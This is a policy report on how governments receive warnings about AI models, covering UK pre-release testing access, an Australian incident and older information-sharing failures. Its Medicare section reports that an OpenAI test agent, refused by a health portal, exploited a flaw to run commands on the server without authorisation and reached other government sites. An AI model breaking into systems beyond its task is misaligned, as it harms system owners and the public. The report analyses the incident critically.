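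In a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his parliamentary committee had asked to meet AISI in July and had eventually been offered a date in the recess. His letter concerned an inquiry into work and business and did not mention Mythos. In January, the government had told MPs that it would not give a running commentary on which models AISI was testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the system was also voluntary, MPs had little way of noticing that access had stopped.

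The senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early tests of Fable and Astra, unless American testers had finished testing each model first. Business Standard treated the request as a change of policy, which seems the more natural reading.

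The stated reason was that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. There is some case for this, since each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model increases the risk of theft, and a government's first duty is to its own hospitals. But British hospitals use much of the same software. If Heron finds a flaw in it, they need the patch as badly as American hospitals do, and attackers can target whichever country patches last.

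If governments test a model one after another, the first can also use up all the time before release. Suppose the US government gets Heron on 30 January and takes the full 30 days that the June order allows. It finishes on 1 March, the day of the public release, so AISI gets Heron when everyone else does. To give AISI even two weeks before the release, the developer would have to start the American review by mid-January or postpone the launch.

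No published account shows the White House telling the British government about the policy. According to de Zoete, Britain's AISI learned about the policy, or at least its effects, from Anthropic, which told it at the time of the release that no foreign organisation had Mythos 5.1.

Other governments stood to lose as well. In May, AISI and its Australian counterpart had agreed to share information about frontier capabilities, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. AISI also coordinates an international network on AI evaluation that includes Canada, Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the United States, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). If Australia was counting on AISI for early news of American models, the request indirectly cut off Australia too. The Australian government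 is now planning its own legislation.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski had already warned of the danger in a paper that the University of Surrey publicised in August. They urged Britain to negotiate access guarantees between governments and to add the loss of frontier AI to its national risk registers. Such a guarantee would at least have obliged the US government to tell Britain that it was changing the terms.

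### What Britain got back

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not list all of them. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's testing of a Google model is weak evidence that the White House had dropped the request. Narayan suggested that the access might not last, saying that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

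He also said that the government's central service for monitoring vulnerabilities had cut the time taken to fix the weaknesses it identified from 50 days to eight, which changes how much a month's notice is worth. In the worst case for Heron, attackers get around its safeguards on the day of release. With 30 days' notice, defenders who need 50 days to patch would finish 20 days after release, while those who need eight would finish 22 days before it. Without notice, even the faster defenders would finish eight days after release. The faster a government can patch, the more it loses when nobody tells it about a model beforehand. The eight-day figure covers only weaknesses that the service finds, so most of the country is surely slower.

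In early December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which developers would be open about risks and quick to report incidents. For now, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with testing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The duty would fall on the victim, so if Heron broke into a British hospital, officials would hear about it from the hospital, which might not know that an AI model was responsible.

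### Warning or record?

| Requirement | What officials receive | When they receive it | Does it warn them before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Evidence that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk condition | Within two weeks of the developer knowing | Usually, perhaps by months, but without a release date |
| EU model report | Risks, test results and safeguards | By market entry; full version up to 15 business days later | Barely, and sometimes not at all |
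| Chinese filing | Security assessment, mostly about content | Before a public service opens | Yes, but probably not about cyber skills |
| South Korean results | Risk assessment and incident arrangements | No date tied to release | Only if the developer happens to send them early |
| British access | The model itself, if the developer agrees | Whenever the developer agrees | Yes, while the access lasts |

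Officials learn most from the British arrangement when it works, because AISI can run the model itself rather than rely on the company's account of what it can do. It is also the only one of the five arrangements that a foreign government can stop with a request. The EU notice is much harder to withhold, because a developer that fails to give notice of a model it sells in Europe is breaking the law, regardless of what the White House prefers.

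The EU could get more from its two documents by connecting them. In July the AI Office knows that Heron is coming, but unless it asks, it doesn't find out what the model can do until March, when Heron is already on sale.

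## How did news of the OpenAI Medicare breach move through the Australian government?

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed the Australian government to say that one of its AI agents had broken into a Medicare website in June. The email reported an incident involving an unreleased internal agent rather than an upcoming release, but officials still had to pass the news between offices as they would with a release notice. Outsiders can see how they did so because on 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from them in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

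The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after the event, and sent its email 29 days later. The news then took nine days to cross the government:

$$54 + 29 + 9 = 92$$

The 54-day figure is a maximum and the 29-day figure a minimum, because OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August. Either way, 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. Officials account for only the other nine days, about a tenth of the delay, but they could have shortened that part without OpenAI's help.

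### The 83 days before the email

OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. It was still Thursday 18 June in San Francisco, which is the date many reports give.

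After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

When the government announced the breach on 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the institute's, appeared to have been entirely normal, Information Age reported. The November timeline is less reassuring because it includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute. The number of sites also grew, and by early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information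 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the break-in when it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why Services Australia missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI went back through its records only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, several weeks into the first 54 days, and it then had billions of test and training runs to search. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't found.

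The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some of that work was probably necessary, since the company was looking into many other incidents and had to establish what the agent had done on a server it didn't own. But Services Australia held the server's logs and could have helped. In the meantime, the flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it.

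OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian's Australian edition. Altman may not have known about the breach by then. Nine days later, OpenAI sent the news to a public mailbox, even though it could get a meeting with the deputy prime minister.

### From the inbox to the Signals Directorate

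The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, when it was a working morning in San Francisco. The table shows how long the news then took to reach each office.

| Who heard | When | Time since the email arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's cybersecurity team | Friday 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| Other technology executives at the agency | Monday 14 September | 4 days |
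| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Tuesday 15 September, 5.26 p.m. | 5 days 15 hours |
| Gallagher's senior advisers | Thursday 17 September | 7 days |
| Offices of the prime minister, the deputy prime minister and four colleagues | Saturday 19 September | 9 days |
| AI Safety Institute, National Office of Cyber Security and National Cyber Security Coordinator | Saturday 19 September | 9 days |

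OpenAI had written to the agency's address for reporting possible security flaws, which is used by members of the public, mostly researchers. The choice had some logic, since the company described its subject as a "security vulnerability". But a researcher who writes to such an address is usually warning that somebody could break in, whereas OpenAI was reporting that its own software already had.

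Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day, which explains only part of the 35½-hour delay. A check at the same time every day would have found the email within 24 hours. It arrived before dawn on Thursday, so a check that afternoon should have caught it. Either nobody checked the inbox later that day, or somebody did and missed the email.

The team began to triage the email on Friday afternoon. On Monday staff started "initial validation", checking whether the flaw was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other executives an early warning about a potential vulnerability. Analysts in the agency's operations centre, which is staffed around the clock, worked on it overnight. The timeline has no entry for the analysts on Saturday or Sunday, although they would have been on duty.

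On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission. The agency escalated the matter only after this confirmation. It told ASD, the intelligence agency that also leads Australia's cyber defence, at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

Checking an ordinary tip before calling ASD is sensible, because many tips are wrong and ASD would soon pay less attention to an agency that called about every one. Anyone can also write an email claiming to come from OpenAI, but the team could have tested that claim by ringing the company, which had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. ASD was most concerned with whether an AI company's agent had got into a government server. Confirming that the flaw existed did not answer that question, since a server can have a flaw that nobody has used.

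The wait also increased the security risk, because the portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after the email arrived. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, later said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a press report. If he is right, attackers could have had ample time to exploit the flaw before the agency closed the portal. They would have had to find it themselves, because OpenAI's email was private, but the agent had found it in about an hour.

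### A "low" rating and a routine meeting

When the agency escalated the incident on Tuesday, it marked the impact as "low". That was reasonable on the facts it had, because the portal held aggregate statistics and nobody had found any sign that the agent had reached personal information. Albanese and Marles both later called the impact minor. The information the agent took has since become public, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News.

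An impact rating covers the damage but not the cause. By that measure, an AI agent that broke into a government server without being told to was no more serious than a student who did the same thing. But this was the first incident of its kind in Australia, and the government would have to decide what to say to OpenAI and work out whether anyone had broken the law and whether agents had got into other departments' systems. Services Australia could answer few of those questions by itself.

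The rating didn't delay the call to ASD, which came the same day, but more likely affected how the agency told its minister. On Wednesday, while ASD was asking OpenAI's Australian staff for more detail, Services Australia decided that McDonald would brief Gallagher's office the next day at a "regular catchup". The delay was short because the meeting happened to be on Thursday. If it had been due the following Monday, the minister might have waited four more days.

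Gallagher's reaction suggests that the agency had misjudged what she would want to know. She asked for an "urgent formal meeting" the day her advisers heard, and it took place on Friday. The facts hadn't changed since Tuesday, but as a minister she had to answer for them in public.

By Friday morning her staff were worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six incidents overseas and had said it would publish those that were ready within six business days. A staff member asked McDonald whether the Medicare breach would be among the next published. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything unless both sides consented. By the eighth day, officials were working on how to keep the breach from becoming public, though many of the offices that needed to know about it still hadn't heard.

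That evening an official in Gallagher's office circulated a formal submission about the breach. It repeated the "low impact" description and warned of media interest, but found no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the government announced a new regulator because of the breach.

### Saturday afternoon

On Saturday 19 September Gallagher's staff told the offices of Albanese, Marles, Burke and three other colleagues about the breach. At 4.24 p.m. one of her representatives texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had brought in the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched in the industry department earlier that year. McDonald replied that it had not, but that he was happy to contact the institute the following week.

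The representative suggested sending the institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This is an odd reason to call in the government's AI specialists, because it concerns how the record would look rather than what the institute could contribute. But the representative was also the first person in the timeline to ask about the institute. Nothing in the agency's response until then had prompted anyone to do so, perhaps because staff were following a procedure for software flaws that is the same whether a person or an AI agent found the flaw.

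The institute heard before Monday. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, soon contacted McDonald herself, as did Matt Wong, an official responsible for cybersecurity at the Department of Home Affairs. The timeline doesn't show who had told them. It probably wasn't McDonald, who had just proposed leaving the institute until the next week. They more likely heard through the ministers' offices that had been told that day. If so, the news passed from the policy channel to part of the operational channel, the opposite of what one might expect.

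It is hard to know what the institute would have done if it had been called earlier. Its staff might have asked OpenAI which model was behind the agent, what safeguards it lacked and where else it had been. ASD had already begun asking OpenAI for context on Wednesday, so some of this work was under way. But ASD's call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was not due until 22 September, and AI specialists could have helped prepare for it.

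### The security team's defence

In the same exchange of texts, McDonald said the team had first worked on "verification, mitigation and hunt", meaning confirming the flaw, limiting the damage and searching the agency's systems for traces of an intruder. He wanted to have the cyber incident "nailed down" before bringing in others.

There is a good case for this. A team dealing with a possible intrusion has limited time, and each office it tells will have questions. By 7.55 p.m. on Saturday, a few hours after the ministers' offices heard, one of Gallagher's senior advisers was asking for more information. An early alarm can also be wrong. If McDonald had told the prime minister on Friday 11 September that OpenAI had hacked Medicare, and the email had turned out to be a hoax, people might have been slower to believe him the next time.

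This defence justifies the delay in telling ministers better than the delay in telling ASD. Calling ASD would have taken minutes, and its staff could have helped with the checking, as they did once they knew. The defence also doesn't explain the first day and a half, when nobody had read the email, or why little apparently happened over the weekend. The agency finished containing the flaw only after verifying it. Work to harden the system was under way on Monday, but the portal stayed up until Tuesday evening.

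In June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The audit summary records that the agency agreed to 10 recommendations. The audit is weak evidence about what went wrong with one email, because it was two years old by the time of the breach and its strongest criticism was about recovering from a major attack.

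### What OpenAI told parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to appear before parliament's joint select committee on AI on 6 October. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and said the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

This is close to the reason McDonald gave. OpenAI investigated for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, which then investigated for four more days before telling ASD. Both had sensible motives, but the delays added up, and Services Australia repeated some of OpenAI's work.

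Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should use the right channels so that several parts of government hear at once. He agreed with a committee member's suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI's notice was late and badly addressed, but the company deserves some credit for sending it voluntarily, because the portal might otherwise still be online with the same flaw.

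The scale of OpenAI's review may help explain where it sent the email. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and a team sending that many notices could easily settle on whatever security address each organisation publishes. Antena 3, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's legal and security staff used AI to write parts of the email to Services Australia, although people checked and sent the final version. Kwon had told the committee that he didn't think AI had been used but would check. The use of AI made little difference to the delay, since the email was clear enough once somebody read it.

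Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. He said that if it found one, it would tell the authorities within days or sooner. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that both companies said they would welcome a law requiring such reports, and acknowledged that for now whether to report was up to them.

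### The review and the planned law

On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert inside OpenAI in August might have told the government about the breach weeks before the company did. The committee also wanted companies that train models in Australia to be required to give security agencies early access to new ones. This condition would place no new duty on companies that train their models elsewhere.

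Albanese published and accepted the 18 recommendations of the government's own review on 10 November. He did not publish its findings, and suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the report showed that Australia already had really good cyber protections. Outsiders can't check his claim against the unpublished findings, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that no government system detected the break-in.

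The review also wasn't independent. The prime minister's department ran it with ASD, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the official documents. These agencies knew the events best, but some were judging their own work. The ministers' statement on the review called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but the public still doesn't know what the reviewers thought of the nine days the news spent inside government.

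Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting by a set time, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Misaligned behaviour means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions, so a developer might have to report an agent that did no damage. Recommendation 4 is to encourage reports of near misses too, which could include the failed attempt on the health institute's data.

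The government plans to legislate the new duties in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, manage serious risks and allow independent evaluation of their models. The AI Safety Institute, which heard about the Medicare breach on the ninth day, would carry out the evaluations. National standards due by the end of 2026 are meant to set a proper way of giving notice, which should prevent incidents from being reported by email to a tip-off inbox, as the Medicare breach was. The government has not said how long companies will have to report an incident.

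A deadline of a few days would have removed most of the 29 days OpenAI took. It would not by itself have shortened the nine days inside government, which depend on what the receiving office is required to do with a notice.

The news also never formally reached the Australian Federal Police. In September Albanese had said that the government would take urgent advice on whether to refer the breach to them. The police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but it is unclear whether a company commits a crime when its agent breaks in without instructions.

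Recommendation 8 is meant to close that gap by asking officials to consider a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Recommendation 4, by contrast, suggests protecting companies that report promptly, on the model of Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. A company in OpenAI's position on 12 August would have to weigh the two. Its lawyers may advise another month of investigation before anyone writes to Canberra if the protection is weak, but very strong protection could let a careless company escape punishment by reporting quickly.

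## How did earlier notices fail to pass between agencies?

Investigators have examined some failures older than the Medicare breach more thoroughly, with sworn witnesses and the power to demand documents. In four of these, one organisation had information that another needed: a ransomware attack on an American fuel pipeline, design flaws in computer processors, a change to an airliner's software, and the travel of two al-Qaeda members. A fifth case, the 2008 repair of a flaw in the internet's address system, went well.

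### Colonial Pipeline: a quick call and slow details

On the morning of 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, discovered that criminals had encrypted its business computers and wanted a ransom. It shut the pipeline and called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours. The FBI told Colonial it would bring CISA, the civilian cyber agency, into a call later that day, and CISA joined just after noon. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, gave this account under oath at a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose transcript was published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

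So CISA heard within hours, but senators still treated the attack as a failure to share information, largely because of what CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, had told them on 11 May. According to CyberScoop's *Colonial Pipeline didn’t tell CISA about ransomware incident*, he said the company had not notified CISA, that he doubted it would have without the FBI, and that CISA was still waiting for technical details.

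Blount disputed the second point. "I can tell you, we would have called him," he said (Breaking Defense, 2021). He told the committee that a separate call had seemed unnecessary once the FBI promised to include CISA. Both men had an interest in their own accounts, since CISA wanted companies to report to it and Blount was defending his company. There is no way to know whether Colonial would have called CISA if the FBI had not offered to include it.

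The missing details mattered more because other companies needed them to check whether DarkSide, the group behind the attack, was in their networks too. These details, called "indicators of compromise", included the internet addresses the attackers had used. CISA's Goldstein (2021) says in *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* that DarkSide had a part in hundreds of other intrusions in the months before the attack. CISA and the FBI published general advice within four days, and CISA briefed more than 8,000 people on a single call, but the agencies didn't add the indicators until later.

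Wales didn't find this alarming, because Colonial's responders had been at work only since the weekend. The FBI may also have caused some of the delay. Blount said CISA circulated the evidence that the FBI was comfortable making public. An agency investigating a crime has reason to hide from the criminals how much it knows.

Colonial also had to keep the energy and pipeline-safety regulators informed. The White House let it do this through the Department of Energy, in one briefing that all of them could attend. Blount found this extremely valuable. Officials who heard about the shortage at the briefing could relax the limits on truck drivers' hours and loads, so that more fuel reached the coast by road.

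The federal plan for pipeline incidents was out of date. *Surface Transportation* (Sherman, 2024), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that the plan dated from 2010 and that the auditors asked in 2019 for an update covering cybersecurity. The responsible agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), had only partly done this by November 2024.

TSA issued a reporting rule faster. Within three weeks of the attack, it ordered the most critical pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a limit it later raised to 24. Under TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024), each agency passes what it receives to the other. This comes close to a forwarding duty but has no deadline. Operators must also report events whose cause they are still investigating, and say in each report who else has been notified.

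It's hard to tell whether the rule works. An inspector general's audit of the pipeline directives, which HSToday summarised, found that TSA had no formal system for tracking whether operators complied, but the audit's examples come from a companion directive on security measures. None of the six recommendations Sherman lists is about passing on incident reports. Congress passed a much wider reporting law in 2022, but its final rule was still under White House review in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

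### Spectre and Meltdown: seven months without a call

Colonial called someone in government on the first day, but the chipmakers that learned of the processor flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown did not. Google's security researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about the flaws in June 2017. A malicious program could use them to read other programs' memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The companies prepared fixes in secret and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the news got out on 3 January.

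Intel told US-CERT, the federal office that issued cyber warnings, about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws only on 3 January, after the website The Register had begun to report on them. The Gazette took that date from the companies' letters to a House committee. Intel said it had seen no need to tell the authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws. Alphabet, Google's parent, wrote that it had left the decision about telling governments to the chipmakers, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*.

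At a Senate hearing that July, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the disclosure, according to MeriTalk. Whoever heard from IBM apparently did not issue a wider warning. Intel had meanwhile alerted a group of customers that reportedly included Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Senator Bill Nelson called this "totally unacceptable". The senators worried that Beijing could have learned about the flaws before Washington did, though this is inferred from who the customers were.

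Intel said in its defence that it had followed standard industry practice, including a guide by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies fix flaws before publishing them. The center's Art Manion, who testified at the hearing, agreed in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that the companies had followed current practice, but thought they had leaned too far towards preventing leaks. The existing guidance already allowed them to tell governments sooner, but the guide left that choice to Intel.

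Manion's organisation was one of those left out, so he wasn't neutral, but he gave specific reasons for thinking the surprise had done harm. Many organisations put considerable effort into working out what the flaws were instead of doing more urgent security work. Some of the fixes were also faulty. An early update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer, and other updates left machines with AMD processors unable to start. He blamed these faults on the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, the lack of lead time.

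CERT/CC was caught by surprise, and its public note on 3 January told people to replace their processors. It soon changed the advice to installing updates. Six months later, Manion gave much more careful advice: safety-critical and industrial systems should not install the updates without significant testing, and many home users might gain little from them. US-CERT could not have written Intel's fixes, but with a month's notice it could have had that kind of advice ready for power stations on the first day.

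The companies had a real reason to keep quiet, since each additional person told about an unfixed flaw might leak it. Manion accepted this, but he knew of no leaks by the federal cyber offices and only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. He may not have heard about every leak, but his figures are better evidence than the companies' general worry.

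The second reason vendors gave him was fairness, since a company that tells one government has to decide which others to tell. Microsoft had partly addressed this with a programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice before the company discloses a flaw. Under that programme, governments would have heard on 4 January, a day after the public did.

The chairmen of the House and Senate committees wrote to CERT/CC about its guidance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*. No federal rule followed that would require a chipmaker to report a flaw nobody has exploited, so a chipmaker in Intel's position could still make the same choice for the same reason.

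### The 737 MAX: one regulator, two offices

Boeing told its regulator about a dangerous change to the 737 MAX, but the office that most needed to know got an out-of-date description. The plane had software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, including those just after take-off, and let it move the tail about four times as far.

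Two parts of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an interest in that change. The certification staff decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, in a different branch of the agency, decided how much training pilots of the older 737 needed to fly it. That same month Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. In 2017 the group approved a short computer course with no simulator sessions and no mention of MCAS.

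The group learned of MCAS's expanded role only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, more than two and a half years after the change. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group. According to the agreement, other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the expanded role. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change.

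The FAA's certification staff knew more about MCAS than its training staff did, but perhaps not enough to see that anyone else needed the information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents described MCAS in fragments and never as one complete function. The reviewers thought that FAA technical staff would probably have asked for a closer examination if they had fully understood it.

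Boeing also had money at stake. The House transportation committee's September 2020 report describes a contract that promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. A company in that position will be careful about what it tells the office that decides on training. A rule requiring certification staff to forward design changes would have given the training staff a second source of information.

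In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the House report. The FAA still let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, specifically including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also told the agency to form interdisciplinary teams to review applications for new airliners, so people from different branches review them together. Manufacturers rarely apply to certify a new airliner, so the teams have had few chances to show whether they would catch another system like MCAS.

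### Two men in San Diego

In early January 2000, while following al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, the CIA obtained a copy of Khalid al-Mihdhar's passport, which contained an American visa. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit drafted a message telling the FBI about the visa, but a CIA desk officer told him not to send it. Hours later she told CIA colleagues that the FBI had received the documents. The Commission could find nobody who claimed to have shared them, and papers from the time contradict her message.

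In March the CIA learned that Mihdhar's companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles in January. Again it did not tell the FBI, and it did not ask the State Department to put the two men on its watchlist. They settled in San Diego, where the telephone directory listed Hazmi under his own name. Mihdhar left the country in June 2000, got a new visa a year later and came back on 4 July 2001.

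An FBI analyst working at the CIA connected the information on 22 August 2001, about 19 months after the CIA first saw the visa and 20 days before the attacks. FBI headquarters sent its New York office a routine request to look for Mihdhar, and the office assigned one agent. On 11 September the two men helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

Part of the delay arose because officials had become more cautious than the secrecy rules required. An agent on the criminal investigation of al-Qaeda's attack on the USS Cole, an American warship, asked to join the August search for Mihdhar. FBI headquarters refused because it believed that "the wall" between intelligence and criminal work kept the agent out. The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case.

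The watchlist failure is harder to blame on secrecy. A joint inquiry by the congressional intelligence committees found that the CIA had reminded its staff in December 1999 to send terrorists' names to the State Department. The officers following Mihdhar a few weeks later had that instruction, but they were concentrating on the meeting in Malaysia and where its participants went next in Asia, and were not thinking about the United States.

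The Commission was cautious about whether earlier notice would have stopped the attacks. It thought that, with more resources and a very different approach, the FBI might have found the men, and that officials could then have held them on immigration grounds or as witnesses in the Cole case. It did not claim that detaining them would certainly have broken up the plot, since the other 17 hijackers would still have been free.

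Congress removed many legal barriers to sharing in 2001, and in 2004 it gave the National Counterterrorism Center a basis in law to bring the agencies' information together. In November 2009, a Nigerian banker warned the American embassy in Abuja that his son had come under the influence of extremists. The embassy promptly passed the warning on and the center received it, but no one connected it with other intelligence or stopped the son from boarding a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly. President Obama said that the government had failed to integrate and understand intelligence it already had.

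### The repair that stayed secret long enough

The domain name system (DNS) turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to slip false answers into it, so that someone who typed in a bank's name could end up at a thief's copy of its site. The flaw affected most of the major DNS software, so no single company could fix it.

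Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, who had long experience with the most widely used DNS software. On 31 March, sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed on a common fix and a common release date. CERT/CC helped contact the other vendors. Many of them released their updates together on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting, and US-CERT published an alert the same day.

Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it at a conference on 6 August. The details became public on 21 July, and working attacks followed within days. Defenders had still had 13 days to install the fix before then. Visitors to Kaminsky's website could test whether their DNS server was vulnerable, and by his count the vulnerable share fell from about 85% in the first days to about half later in July. People who test their own servers are likely to be more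 diligent than average, so the share across the whole internet was probably higher.

Nobody had a legal duty to take part. Every recipient could help write or distribute the fix, and they all knew the date secrecy would end. The engineers also had some luck in that their fix made each DNS query harder to guess, which protects against several kinds of attack, so the update did not show attackers exactly which flaw it was meant to close.

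The chipmakers lacked that advantage. Linux developers write their code in public, so outsiders could see large, hurried changes to how Linux handled memory and guess the reason. Manion noted that information about Spectre and Meltdown began appearing in November 2017, and thought such a large case was unlikely to stay secret for long. The chipmakers were trying to keep a secret that was easier to discover, for twice as long as in 2008, and without the coordinator that had helped then.

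After the DNS repair, the White House budget office told federal agencies in August 2008 to add digital signatures to their web domains by December 2009, but many missed the deadline. The signatures would block such forgeries more thoroughly than the repair did.

### Four causes, and one before them

Lawmakers tend to describe these failures as poor "information sharing", a term that covers several different problems. The table lists them separately and includes a cause that arises before any agency has information to pass on.

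| | Colonial | Spectre and Meltdown | 737 MAX | 11 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours for the news, days for the details | About seven months | Over two and a half years | About 19 months |
| The company said nothing, or described the matter wrongly | No | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| The news went to the wrong recipient | Partly | Yes, to customers only | Partly | No |
| Nobody had a duty to forward it | No, a federal policy called for sharing | Yes | Apparently | No, for the watchlist |
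| Secrecy held it back | Perhaps, for the evidence | Yes | No | Yes, through a misread rule |
| The holder missed what it meant for others | No | Partly | Probably | Yes |

Colonial is the mildest of the four cases. The FBI was a reasonable first call for the victim of a crime. A 2016 presidential directive already asked federal agencies to share news of cyber incidents with one another, though it may not be why the FBI called CISA that morning. The case shows that a company can call the "wrong" office and lose only a few hours if that office knows whom to call next. Services Australia had no such routine for passing on messages sent to the inbox.

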